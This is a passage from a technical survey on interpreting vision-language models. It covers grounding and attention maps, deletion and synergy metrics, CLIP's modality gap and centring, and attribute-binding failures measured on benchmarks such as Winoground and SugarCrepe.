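Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) included such a control in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. They added a module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes down a point that it needs to check in the image. The grounder then uses that point as a query to attend to the image and returns the result to the model as 32 additional vectors.

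On V*, the benchmark of small details in large images, the model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Masking random regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, to 77.7%, while masking the same number of regions chosen by the grounder's attention lowered it by 47.3 points, to 36.5%.

This is strong evidence that the grounder finds the part of the image that the question is about, but it is a favourable case. Training rewarded the grounder for matching the attention map of a separate vision-language model whenever the answer was right, so its map is not a by-product, as the maps of LLaVA's heads are. Each V* question also depends on one small detail, so no model can answer it once that detail is hidden.

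The masking experiment doesn't show that the answer depended on the grounder's attention, because masking pixels hides the detail from the whole model, including the heads of Qwen3-VL. Masking a box drawn by a person who knew the answer could produce an equally large drop. To test the grounder itself, the researchers would have to block its attention to the region while leaving the image unchanged.

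### When deleting the right region changes nothing

Deletion can also make a good map look bad. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) asked a model, "Is there a tennis racket?" When they masked the area inside a human-drawn box around the racket, the model's confidence hardly changed. It could answer "yes" from the question, perhaps with help from the rest of the picture.

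The usual deletion score adds up the model's confidence as more and more of the highlighted patches disappear:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ f(image without its top share k, text) dk

Here f is the model's confidence in its answer. A good map should produce a low score, because removing the most important patches first should quickly lower f. But if the text alone is enough for full confidence, f stays at 1, and even a perfect map gets a score of 1, the worst possible. The reverse test starts from an empty image and adds the highlighted patches. With such text, f is 1 from the start, so even a random map gets the best possible score.

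Ky and colleagues therefore propose to measure only what image and text achieve together. In its simplest form, the quantity is

synergy = f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither)

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 with both the image and the text, 0.3 with the text only, and 0.1 with the image only or with neither. The synergy is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the text alone gives 0.9, the synergy is 0, so the question provides no evidence about the map, whereas the deletion score would have counted against it. The full metric calculates the synergy while masking a growing share of the highlighted patches and words, and again while adding them to an empty input.

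A simpler precaution is to ask every question without the image first and leave out those the model still answers correctly. This wouldn't address another kind of redundancy, in which two regions each contain enough evidence. If a picture contains two clocks showing the same time, masking either one may not change the answer, even if the model used both.

### Gradient-weighted maps and AnswerMap

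Two kinds of map try to connect each patch more closely with the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed the first in 2021 for models with mixed inputs, such as VisualBERT and LXMERT. They multiply each attention weight by a gradient, which is the rate at which the score y of the answer would change if that weight increased slightly. They then set negative products to zero and average over the H heads of a layer:

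āᵢⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ max(0, αᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂αᵢⱼ)

In the example of the full cup, the first patch gets 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which the method sets to 0, so this patch, which counts against the answer, disappears from the map. The second patch gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A sink with a near-zero value also becomes dark, because changing its weight would hardly change the score. The method combines the results across layers to account for information that passes through several tokens before reaching the answer.

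A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but removing a patch is a large change. If a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero even for a patch whose removal would change the answer.

*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method that uses neither attention nor gradients. It cuts the image into, for example, eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the model on its own, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. From the model's scores for "yes" and "no", it calculates the probability of "yes". The value of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

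Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion, an older method that covers one cell at a time and records the change in the answer.

Two tests compare these maps in Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first, the model points at the object that a RefCOCOg phrase describes, and the AUC is the probability that the map gives that point a higher value than a random cell. In the second, the researchers grey out the top eight of 64 cells and count how many of the model's correct answers on TextVQA and GQA change.

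| Map | Agreement with the model's own pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Weighting attention by gradients clearly helps in both tests. Plain attention did worse than a random map at matching where the model pointed, and hiding the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers on GQA than hiding random cells. Attention sinks in the background could produce this pattern.

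The low AUC for plain attention is hard to reconcile with the values of around 80% for selected layers in *Seeing but Not Believing*. The two studies used different models and images, and one scored a single point while the other scored whole regions, but neither result explains the other. The comparison also omits localization heads, which had done well on RefCOCOg in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion is small on TextVQA. Its map shows where the model recognizes something in a separate strip, rather than what the model relied on when it had the whole picture. A phrase such as "third from right" may be impossible to judge from a strip that contains only one of the objects.

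Multiplying rows by columns can also make the map show objects that aren't there. If one cup is in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a high probability of "yes". The map then marks all four corners, including the two that are empty.

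## Matched images and captions that lie far apart in CLIP

CLIP encodes images and text separately, so it has no attention weights between words and patches. Researchers instead look at how close its image and text vectors are. Even matching images and captions lie far apart, and an image is usually closer to unrelated images than to its own caption.

### How wide the gap is

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS-COCO through CLIP and found that the image vectors and the caption vectors did not overlap. They coined the term "modality gap" for this separation and also found such gaps in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

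To measure the gap, they scaled every vector to length 1 and subtracted the mean caption vector from the mean image vector:

g = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i and yᵢ is the vector of its caption. The length of g is the distance between the mean image vector and the mean caption vector, which was 0.82 in CLIP. It would be 0 if the means coincided, and 2 if all image vectors lay at one point on the sphere and all caption vectors at the opposite point.

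This distance does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) therefore take the average distance between an image and its own caption and divide it by a total that also includes the distances among images and among captions. The same image-caption distance then counts for more in a model whose images lie close together.

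### A right ranking with a low similarity

Suppose a joint embedding has only three dimensions and contains two photographs with their captions:

| Object | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| Plate | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −2) |

Every vector has length √5, so each cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 5. The photograph of the cup has a cosine similarity of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 with its own caption, −4/5 = −0.8 with the caption of the plate, and 4/5 = 0.8 with the other photograph.

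Judged by closeness alone, the photograph of the cup belongs with the photograph of the plate and seems unrelated to its own caption. But a model choosing between the two captions would still pick the right one, because its similarity to the photograph is −0.6 and the wrong caption's is −0.8. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the wrong caption would get a probability of about two in a billion. The contrastive loss is then practically zero, so training would barely move the photograph closer to its caption.

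In this example, the first two coordinates encode the object, and the third encodes only whether the vector comes from a photograph or a caption. Centring, which subtracts each modality's mean from its vectors, sets the third coordinate to zero. The mean photograph is (0.5, 0.5, 2) and the mean caption is (0.5, 0.5, −2), so the cup's photograph and caption both become (0.5, −0.5, 0). Their cosine similarity rises to 1 and the photograph's similarity to the wrong caption falls to −1, though real vectors don't align this exactly.

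Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the same effect in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, using three points per modality in a plane. The loss and its gradient were close to zero whenever each point's nearest neighbour in the other modality was its match, even if a gap remained between the modalities.

### Separation before training

The gap exists before CLIP is trained. Liang and colleagues ran photographs through a ResNet, an older type of image network, with random weights. Pairs of output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In CLIP's trained encoders, the average was 0.47 for images and 0.51 for texts, whereas random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions average close to 0. The researchers call this the cone effect because all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

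Each new set of random weights produces a different cone. When Liang and colleagues initialised a model 25 times and fed it the same data, they got 25 separate clusters. The embeddings from CLIP's two encoders would therefore start in separate clusters even if both encoders processed photographs.

In March 2026, Chowers and colleagues described how training can preserve this initial separation. They start from two tight clusters that are far apart. The gradient first removes the differences within each cluster along the line joining the two clusters, so all images have the same value on this line, like the third coordinate in the example. From then on, the pull of the right caption and the push of the wrong ones cancel out along the line, and training aligns the pairs only in the other directions. The proof assumes that each caption's probabilities add up to 1 over all images, and vice versa.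 In their simulations, this was approximately true late in training but not at the beginning.

Liang and colleagues tested how much the gap depends on the initial positions of the image and text vectors by training two versions of CLIP from scratch on MS-COCO. In the ordinary version, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 afterwards. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which reduced the gap to 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75. The initial separation therefore affects the size of the gap, but training produces a gap more than half as large even when the vectors start close together.

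### The contrastive loss at low temperature

*Mind the Gap* also contains evidence that the loss keeps images and captions apart. The researchers shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other in small steps and recalculated the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, while at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. The result at 0.01 is weaker evidence than it seems, because training had already fitted the vectors to this distance, and other changes might also have raised the loss. But when the researchers fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, the gap also shrank as the temperature rose.

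*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment that removed the causes earlier work had proposed, including separate starting positions. There was still a gap after training, which the paper suggests calling a "contrastive gap".

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (July 2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two image encoders with the same architecture and initial weights to match two altered views of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs moved apart to a distance of 0.75, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder a vector came from. At a temperature of 0.09, the distance was only 0.07. A gap can therefore form without text or different initial weights.

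Their explanation is that ranking errors greatly increase the loss when the temperature is low. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to its own caption and 0.30 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this image is about 5.0. If the captions are too alike for the model to rank them correctly, it can reduce the loss to about 2.6 by halving all differences in similarity. This barely raises the loss for images with a wide margin in favour of the right caption. At a temperature of 1, halving the differences would only reduce the first image's loss from 0.72 to 0.71.

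When an image has nearly the same similarity to every caption, it can't coincide with its own caption without nearly coinciding with all the others. The captions therefore end up in a tight cluster some distance from the image.

The two accounts from 2026 are compatible. Chowers and colleagues explain why a gap can persist when the ranking is correct, and Mager and colleagues explain why a gap forms when some errors are unavoidable.

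### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues consider it more important that captions leave out much of what images show. A photograph of a dog on a beach may also show a kite, two boats and a cloudy sky, but its caption may mention only the dog. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it can't select the details that the caption mentions. This limits how closely it can match the text, and the model instead reduces its loss by pushing all images and all texts further apart.

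To test this, the researchers used pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of these attributes the captions mentioned. They also trained CLIP models on 12 million real image-text pairs with altered captions. They conclude that the imbalance of information between image and caption is the main cause of the gap.

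The experiment with matching digit encoders shows that a gap doesn't require sparse captions, because neither view of a digit systematically contained less information than the other. The views still differed in rotation, cropping and noise, so neither encoder could fully predict the other's input, and uncertainty about the matching item could still be a cause. Sparse captions may be just the most common source of the ranking errors that Mager and colleagues describe.

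The cause of the gap was still disputed in September 2026. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that most studies had tested their explanations on small numbers of pairs. Under all these explanations, a matching pair can have a low similarity score, which matters more than the cause to someone reading a single score.

### What closing the gap does to accuracy

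Narrowing the gap does not consistently improve CLIP's answers, which suggests that the gap is not a sign of poor matching. Liang and colleagues tested this with zero-shot classification, a common test in which researchers turn each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and assign an image to the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity. They shifted the vectors by different amounts and reported the best result for each of five datasets. A smaller gap was best on two datasets and a larger one on three. The best shift raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and by less than one point on the others.

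Chowers and colleagues found equally inconsistent effects in several newer models. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with a larger gap tended to do slightly better. However, model size and other factors were more closely related to performance, and after accounting for them, the researchers found that models with a smaller gap tended to do better.

They also explain why shifting the vectors doesn't help. For each class in a dataset, they ranked the other classes from nearest to farthest, once by mean image vectors and once by mean text vectors. They then measured how much the two rankings differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for reversed. For CLIP, the difference was 0.34 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but about 0.50 on datasets with 100 classes, which is what two random rankings would score. A shift moves all vectors of a modality together, so it can't correct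 these differences.

Chowers and colleagues then found a way to close much of the gap without affecting accuracy. They removed the part of g that lies along the differences between the texts and shifted the texts by what remained. This changes the squared distance from an image to every text by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the same. In the example with the cup and the plate, adding (0, 0, 4) to both captions moves each onto its photograph. The cosine similarity of a matching pair rises from −0.6 to 1, but each photograph still has the same nearest caption.

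Closing the gap with this shift did make predictions change less often when the researchers added random noise to the text vectors. It also improved accuracy on a set of visual questions with reworded answers.

### Predictions that pile up on a few classes

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, examined why the ordinary shift can reduce accuracy. It subtracts αg from every image vector x and adds αg to the text vector t of every class c. Before rescaling to length 1, the new score is

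(x − αg) · (t_c + αg) = x · t_c + α x · g − α g · t_c − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class. The third term, −α g · t_c, adds a bonus that depends on the class but not on the image. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.28 for "cat" and 0.25 for "fox", and that g · t_c is −0.30 for "cat" and −0.40 for "fox". With α = 0.5, the bonuses are 0.15 and 0.20. "Fox" now scores higher than "cat", 0.45 to 0.43, and other photographs may change to "fox" for the same reason.

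The researchers tested this on ten classification datasets. At α = 0.5, where the two shifts add up to g, classes with a larger bonus tended to receive more predictions (average rank correlation 0.74). In the worst setting for each dataset, 33,804 correct predictions in total became wrong and 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, the five most frequent wrong classes accounted for 67.2% of the new errors. Some of the datasets have only ten classes, which raises this figure, but it was 39.1% in the best settings on the same datasets.

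When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the scores, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most. This is good evidence that the bonus causes part of the damage. The bonus also explains why the shift used by Chowers and colleagues is harmless, since the part of g they keep gives every text the same bonus.

### One set of vectors, three uses

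The effect of closing the gap also depends on how the vectors are used. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) compares three uses in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. In classification, the model picks a class name for an image. In standard retrieval, it ranks captions for an image or images for a caption. In mixed retrieval, it is given an image or a text and has to find the matching item of the other kind in a pool that contains both.

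In every model and dataset they tested, a single direction accounted for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the two means. They altered the vectors in four ways, with the following average effects:

| Change to the vectors | Classification accuracy (points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average along this direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
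| Delete the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mean recall is the average of the shares of correct items found in the top 1, 5 and 10 results. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results.

All four changes helped mixed retrieval because the unchanged vectors almost always failed there. In a larger test, the unchanged vectors had an NDCG@10 of 0.0002, and centring raised it to 0.2417. The first score was so low because other items of the query's own kind ranked above the matching item, just as the photograph of the cup in the three-dimensional example is closer to the photograph of the plate than to its own caption.

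Centring (the last row of the table) had the best result in all three uses. The shift that Sato and colleagues studied moves both means to a shared point, whereas centring moves each mean to zero, so no shared component is left to bias classification towards particular classes. The gain in classification is an average, though, and Sato and colleagues found that centring's effect on accuracy varied between datasets.

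### Closing the gap during training

Training CLIP to have a smaller gap doesn't guarantee better performance either. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO in several ways. In one, they raised the temperature. In another, they replaced some of the wrong captions for an image with other images, so that moving all images away from all captions no longer lowered the loss.

| Training | Distance between means | Right caption ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
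|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 |
| Mixed candidates, ratio 0.01 | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| Mixed candidates, ratio 0.50 | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 |

Accuracy was by far the worst when the gap was smallest. A high temperature brings matching pairs together but also weakens the pressure to separate an image from nearly correct captions.

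Average closeness can still help compare whole models if researchers also measure how widely the vectors spread. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP models with 30 combinations of image and text encoders. On MS-COCO, the distance between matching pairs and the spread of the image vectors together explained about 81% of the variation in zero-shot performance among models left out of the fit. Larger text encoders spread the image vectors more evenly but moved matching pairs further apart. With most image encoders, performance fell once the text encoder exceeded a certain size.

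### Plots in two dimensions

Papers often illustrate the modality gap with a scatter plot of images and captions in two colours. The plot depends heavily on how the researcher reduces CLIP's vectors from hundreds of dimensions to two. In the example of the cup and the plate, plotting the first and third coordinates shows two distant clusters, while plotting the first and second puts each caption exactly on top of its photograph.

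Some plots exaggerate the gap between images and texts. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of CLIP's dimensions have similar means for both, but that two selected dimensions are enough to separate them perfectly. Such plots are often made with principal component analysis, which uses the directions in which the data vary most. In the models that Sharma and Saxena tested, the first of these directions almost coincided with the direction of the gap, so a plot of this kind would show the gap along its main axis.

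Other plots can hide a separation. UMAP, another common method, is designed to preserve which points are neighbours. After training with mixed candidates, Mager and colleagues saw no clear separation in a UMAP plot, but a linear classifier distinguished image vectors from text vectors with 54% to 74% accuracy, depending on the mixing ratio, compared with 50% for guessing. A plot should therefore be reported with the distance between the image and text means and the accuracy of such a classifier.

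### What to report in place of a raw cosine

Since CLIP's training rewards ranking, the most useful figure for an image and a phrase is the rank of the phrase among alternatives. The margin, or the similarity to the right caption minus that to the best wrong one, shows how clear the decision was. For the photograph of the cup, the values are:

| Treatment of the vectors | Right caption | Wrong caption | Margin | Rank of right caption |
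|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Captions shifted by (0, 0, 4) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Centred | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Margins are comparable only between vectors that have been processed the same way. Their effect on the caption probabilities also depends on the temperature. A margin of 0.05 makes the right caption about 150 times as probable as the wrong one at a temperature of 0.01, but only 1.6 times as probable at 0.1.

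Similarities are easier to interpret after centring, since zero then roughly means "no more alike than average". The means should come from a large set of images and captions similar to the pairs being tested, preferably one that excludes those pairs. If the means come from only two pairs, the two centred vectors in each modality point in opposite directions whatever the pictures show. Centring doesn't make images and texts fully interchangeable. Sharma and Saxena could still distinguish image vectors from text vectors afterwards in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

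A high rank can also be misleading if the same phrase ranks high for many unrelated images, much as some patches receive attention from every word. Testing the same phrase with different images reveals this. Even a phrase that passes this test has been matched only to the image as a whole, not to particular patches.

Finally, the rank depends on the alternatives. Picking "a white cup" from 5,000 random captions requires little more than recognising a cup. The test is much harder if the alternatives include captions with the right words in the wrong relation.

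## Wrong captions that lie close to the image in CLIP

CLIP can also place an image close to a phrase that describes it wrongly. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car. In CLIP, this photograph has a higher similarity to "blue vintage car" than to "green vintage car". Each word of the wrong phrase matches something in the photograph, but the blue object is the scooter.

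Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. A bag-of-words model represents the words or objects but not how they belong together.

### Adding up word vectors

The simplest bag-of-words text encoder adds up one vector per word. Suppose that the four dimensions of a space stand for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". The caption "red cube, blue sphere" then has the vector

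(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

and "blue cube, red sphere" has the vector

(0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves that if a text encoder's output depends only on which words occur in a caption, two captions with the same words have the same similarity to every possible image. A better image encoder therefore wouldn't help distinguish them.

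Such an encoder could still do well in ordinary retrieval, where wrong captions usually contain wrong words. For example, if the encoder had a fifth dimension for "green", the caption "green cube, blue sphere" would have a cosine similarity of only 0.75 to the right caption.

CLIP's text encoder is close to this simple case. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares the vector of a two-word phrase with the sum of its words' vectors, and finds them nearly as similar as in Word2Vec, an older model that represents single words. But the small difference between the phrase's vector and the sum may still contain the binding.

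### Tests that keep the words and change their order

Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground in 2022. Each of its items has two images and two captions, and both captions use the same words in a different order. A model gets the group score for an item only if it picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives these results, in percent:

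| Model | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 31.25 | 11.00 | 8.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.25 | 13.25 | 10.75 |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.75 | 17.00 | 13.25 |

If two captions have almost the same vector, the same image is usually the best match for both, which is wrong for one of them. Independent guesses would avoid this error more often, so a group score below guessing doesn't mean that the models tend to score false captions above true ones.

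Chat models, which process image and text together, do far better. GPT-4.1 had a group score of 69.75, and *Test-Time Matching* (2025) raised this to 91.38, above the human estimate of 85.5, by matching each item's images and captions jointly. Joint matching is easier than the original scoring, which the human estimate uses, because there are only two ways to pair two images with two captions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues popularised the bag-of-words description of CLIP in 2023 with ARO, a benchmark of attributes, relations and word order. Some of its wrong captions are nonsense. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) quotes one that begins "a dirt with a small road on a red moped", which a language model could reject without the picture.

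SugarCrepe, by Hsieh and colleagues, uses fluent wrong captions made by adding, replacing or swapping words in a correct caption. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a model with a large language model as its text encoder improved on several kinds of added and replaced words, but still had relatively low accuracy on swapped objects and attributes.

### What each encoder keeps

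All these tests compare images with text, so a failure could come from either encoder or from the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues examined the encoders separately. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour or texture from CLIP's image vector. They did the same with the caption's vector. No combination of two objects and their attributes appeared in both the training and the test data.

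The three datasets were CLEVR, with simple shapes, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, with animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on whether it stands on the left or the right, so a classifier could use position as a shortcut. The researchers built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last two columns show accuracy at choosing between the right caption and one with swapped attributes, first with the original CLIP and then with the researchers' correction.

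| Dataset | Classifier on image vectors | Classifier on text vectors | Right caption chosen, CLIP | Right caption chosen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

The researchers compare the CLEVR classifiers with a baseline of 12%, the chance of guessing one colour out of eight. This is too low for a test of binding. A classifier that detected both colours in the scene but picked at random which belonged to the cube would be right about 56% of the time, slightly more than half because the two objects sometimes share a colour. The CLEVR classifiers also score well above 56%.

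As a further control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to name the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Classifiers reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. The text result suggests that a text encoder preserves much of the binding even if training never requires it, so the result for CLIP's image vectors is the more informative one.

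The image vectors also remained informative in more crowded scenes, although accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In another experiment, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among red cubes and green spheres, where neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the image with captions did no better than guessing.

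### A linear map for the text vectors

How can both vectors contain the binding if their similarity doesn't reflect it? Suppose that the first of three dimensions represents the words and objects, the text encoder stores the binding in the second, and the image encoder stores it in the third:

| Item | Original vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (3, 0, 1) | unchanged |
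| "Red cube, blue sphere" | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| "Blue cube, red sphere" | (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1) |

Both captions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the image. A linear map that moves the second number of each caption's embedding to the third place changes the similarities to 1 and 0.8.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a map from data. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied each text vector t by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector v:

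score = v · (A t)

They trained A with CLIP's contrastive loss and added captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The last column of the first table of results above shows the effect. On PUG:SPARE, the right caption also ranked first among all captions in the dataset for 90% of images, up from 6%. On CLEVR, matching improved greatly even though the modality gap grew slightly, so closing the gap can't explain the improvement.

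The gains on photographs were smaller. With a smaller version of CLIP and a map trained on MS-COCO, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%. But a map trained without swapped captions reached 69%, so more than half of this gain may come from adapting to MS-COCO's captions. On ARO's relations, the gain depended on training with swapped captions. Accuracy was 82% with them, 59% without them and 63% for the original CLIP.

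The map doesn't generalise to new pairs of attribute and object. Its accuracy was 1.29% on a version of CLEVR in which some pairs, such as "brown cube", never occurred in training, compared with 94.3% when each pair occurred in training but the two-object combinations were new. The first score is so low that the map may have learned to reject unfamiliar pairs. CLIP's vectors contain the binding, but the researchers found no general rule for translating it from text to images.

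Still, the result shows that a false caption can be as close to the image as the true one even when both vectors contain the information that distinguishes the captions.

### Is the task impossible for a single vector?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, a different group from the one that studied localization heads, argue that CLIP's errors are unavoidable. They ask where an ideal encoder would place images and captions if each had one vector of length 1 and cosine similarity were the only measure of a match. They require the space to do four things:

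- recognise which objects are present and keep images of the same object together
- distinguish scenes in which attributes have been swapped between objects
- represent where objects are and how they are placed relative to each other
- represent negation, as in "not a chair"

They conclude that a space that does the first can't do any of the others. To show this for binding, they start with a simplified world in which the objects are mutually exclusive and each has one standard image. They look for the vector for an image of a cube and a sphere that is as similar as possible to images of either object and as dissimilar as possible to everything else. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, rescaled to length 1.

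They then assume that an attribute such as "red" shifts the vector of any object in the same direction by the same amount. Before rescaling, the image of a red cube and a blue sphere becomes

(1 − δ)(cube + sphere) + p · red + q · blue

where δ, p and q are constants. A blue cube and a red sphere give the same expression, so the images coincide. This is the sum of word vectors again, this time on the image side.

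The weak point in the argument is the step from recognising objects to maximising similarity. Recognition requires only that the image be closer to "cube" than to any absent object. If we add a fifth dimension for binding to the four in the first example, the two scenes can be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.5). Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.49 to "cube" and 0 to an absent object that has its own dimension, but the scenes' similarity to each other is 0.88, so they no longer coincide.

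Lo reached the same conclusion formally in August 2026. He wrote his own version of the conditions, covering object recognition and the choice of the right caption, and proved that vectors satisfying them exist. Binding is therefore possible in principle, but his conditions are not identical to those of Kang and colleagues, and his proof doesn't settle their argument about negation. They place "not chair" exactly opposite "chair", which makes "not chair" and "not penguin" as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although most pictures fit both negated phrases.

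The linear map conflicts with Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't repair them. If swapped scenes had the same vector, no linear map could separate them, so CLIP evidently doesn't place its vectors where the derivation predicts. The map doesn't refute their broader claim that no space meets all four requirements, because it was itself far from ideal. Trained on MS-COCO, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where most captions name a single object, from 56% to 46%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped captions, did about as well on swaps and lost only 3 points on ImageNet, so the map's larger loss may not reflect a trade-off.

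### How little training rewards binding

If the geometry allows binding, why doesn't CLIP learn to match it across image and text? Lo calculates how much a model can gain from it when each training step compares the right caption with one wrong caption. Let π be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and π′ the probability that a randomly drawn one happens to contain the same words. If other captions are easy to reject, binding lowers the loss by at most about

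(π + π′) · ln 2

If only one in 10,000 comparisons involves captions that differ only in which object is red, the gain is at most 0.00007. This isn't an estimate for CLIP, which compares each image with thousands of wrong captions at once, but such pairs are rare among ordinary captions from the web.

The experiments with the linear map fit this account. On CLEVR, the map reached 95% accuracy even without swapped captions, probably because captions made from three shapes and eight colours often differ only in which colour goes with which shape. With MS-COCO's more varied captions, leaving out the swaps lowered accuracy on one of ARO's word-order tests from 81% to 32%.

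Lo also measured how far apart text encoders place captions with swapped attributes. This distance limits how strongly any image can favour the correct caption. Across 14 models, accuracy was lower on the kinds of SugarCrepe captions with smaller average distances, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation compares averages for a few kinds of caption, so it is weak evidence about individual captions.

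### Harmless changes of wording

A text encoder should separate captions that mean different things and place captions that mean the same thing close together. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested the second requirement with 190 search queries, seven CLIP-like models and about a million video frames. They changed each query slightly, for example by adding a full stop or a typo or by rephrasing it, and compared how the models ranked the frames.

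Their measure of instability runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with no results in common, and gives more weight to the top results. The estimated baseline was 0.568. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the results considerably, and even a full stop changed them somewhat. Shuffling the words of a shortened query had less effect than reducing the query to its nouns or keywords, as expected of a bag-of-words model.

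This doesn't show that search quality fell by the same amount. A million frames may include hundreds of equally good results for "a person riding a bicycle", so a ranking can swap some for others without getting worse. The formula is also strict. It counts two top-ten lists that share eight frames as only 67% alike, because it divides the eight shared frames by the 12 that appear in either list.

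The model that uses Llama-3 as its text encoder was less sensitive to paraphrases than the others, but it did poorly when the researchers reduced queries to keywords. Together with the swap results, this means that the distance between two text vectors is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A swap that reverses who is wearing the red hat may move the vector only slightly, and much less than a synonym does.

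### Longer captions in newer encoders

In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested newer encoders, including SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. They took captions with up to 12 elements (objects, attributes and relations) and made one false version per element, for example by replacing "sofa" with "chair". They then split each caption into short statements, each about one element, and made the same replacements in those statements.

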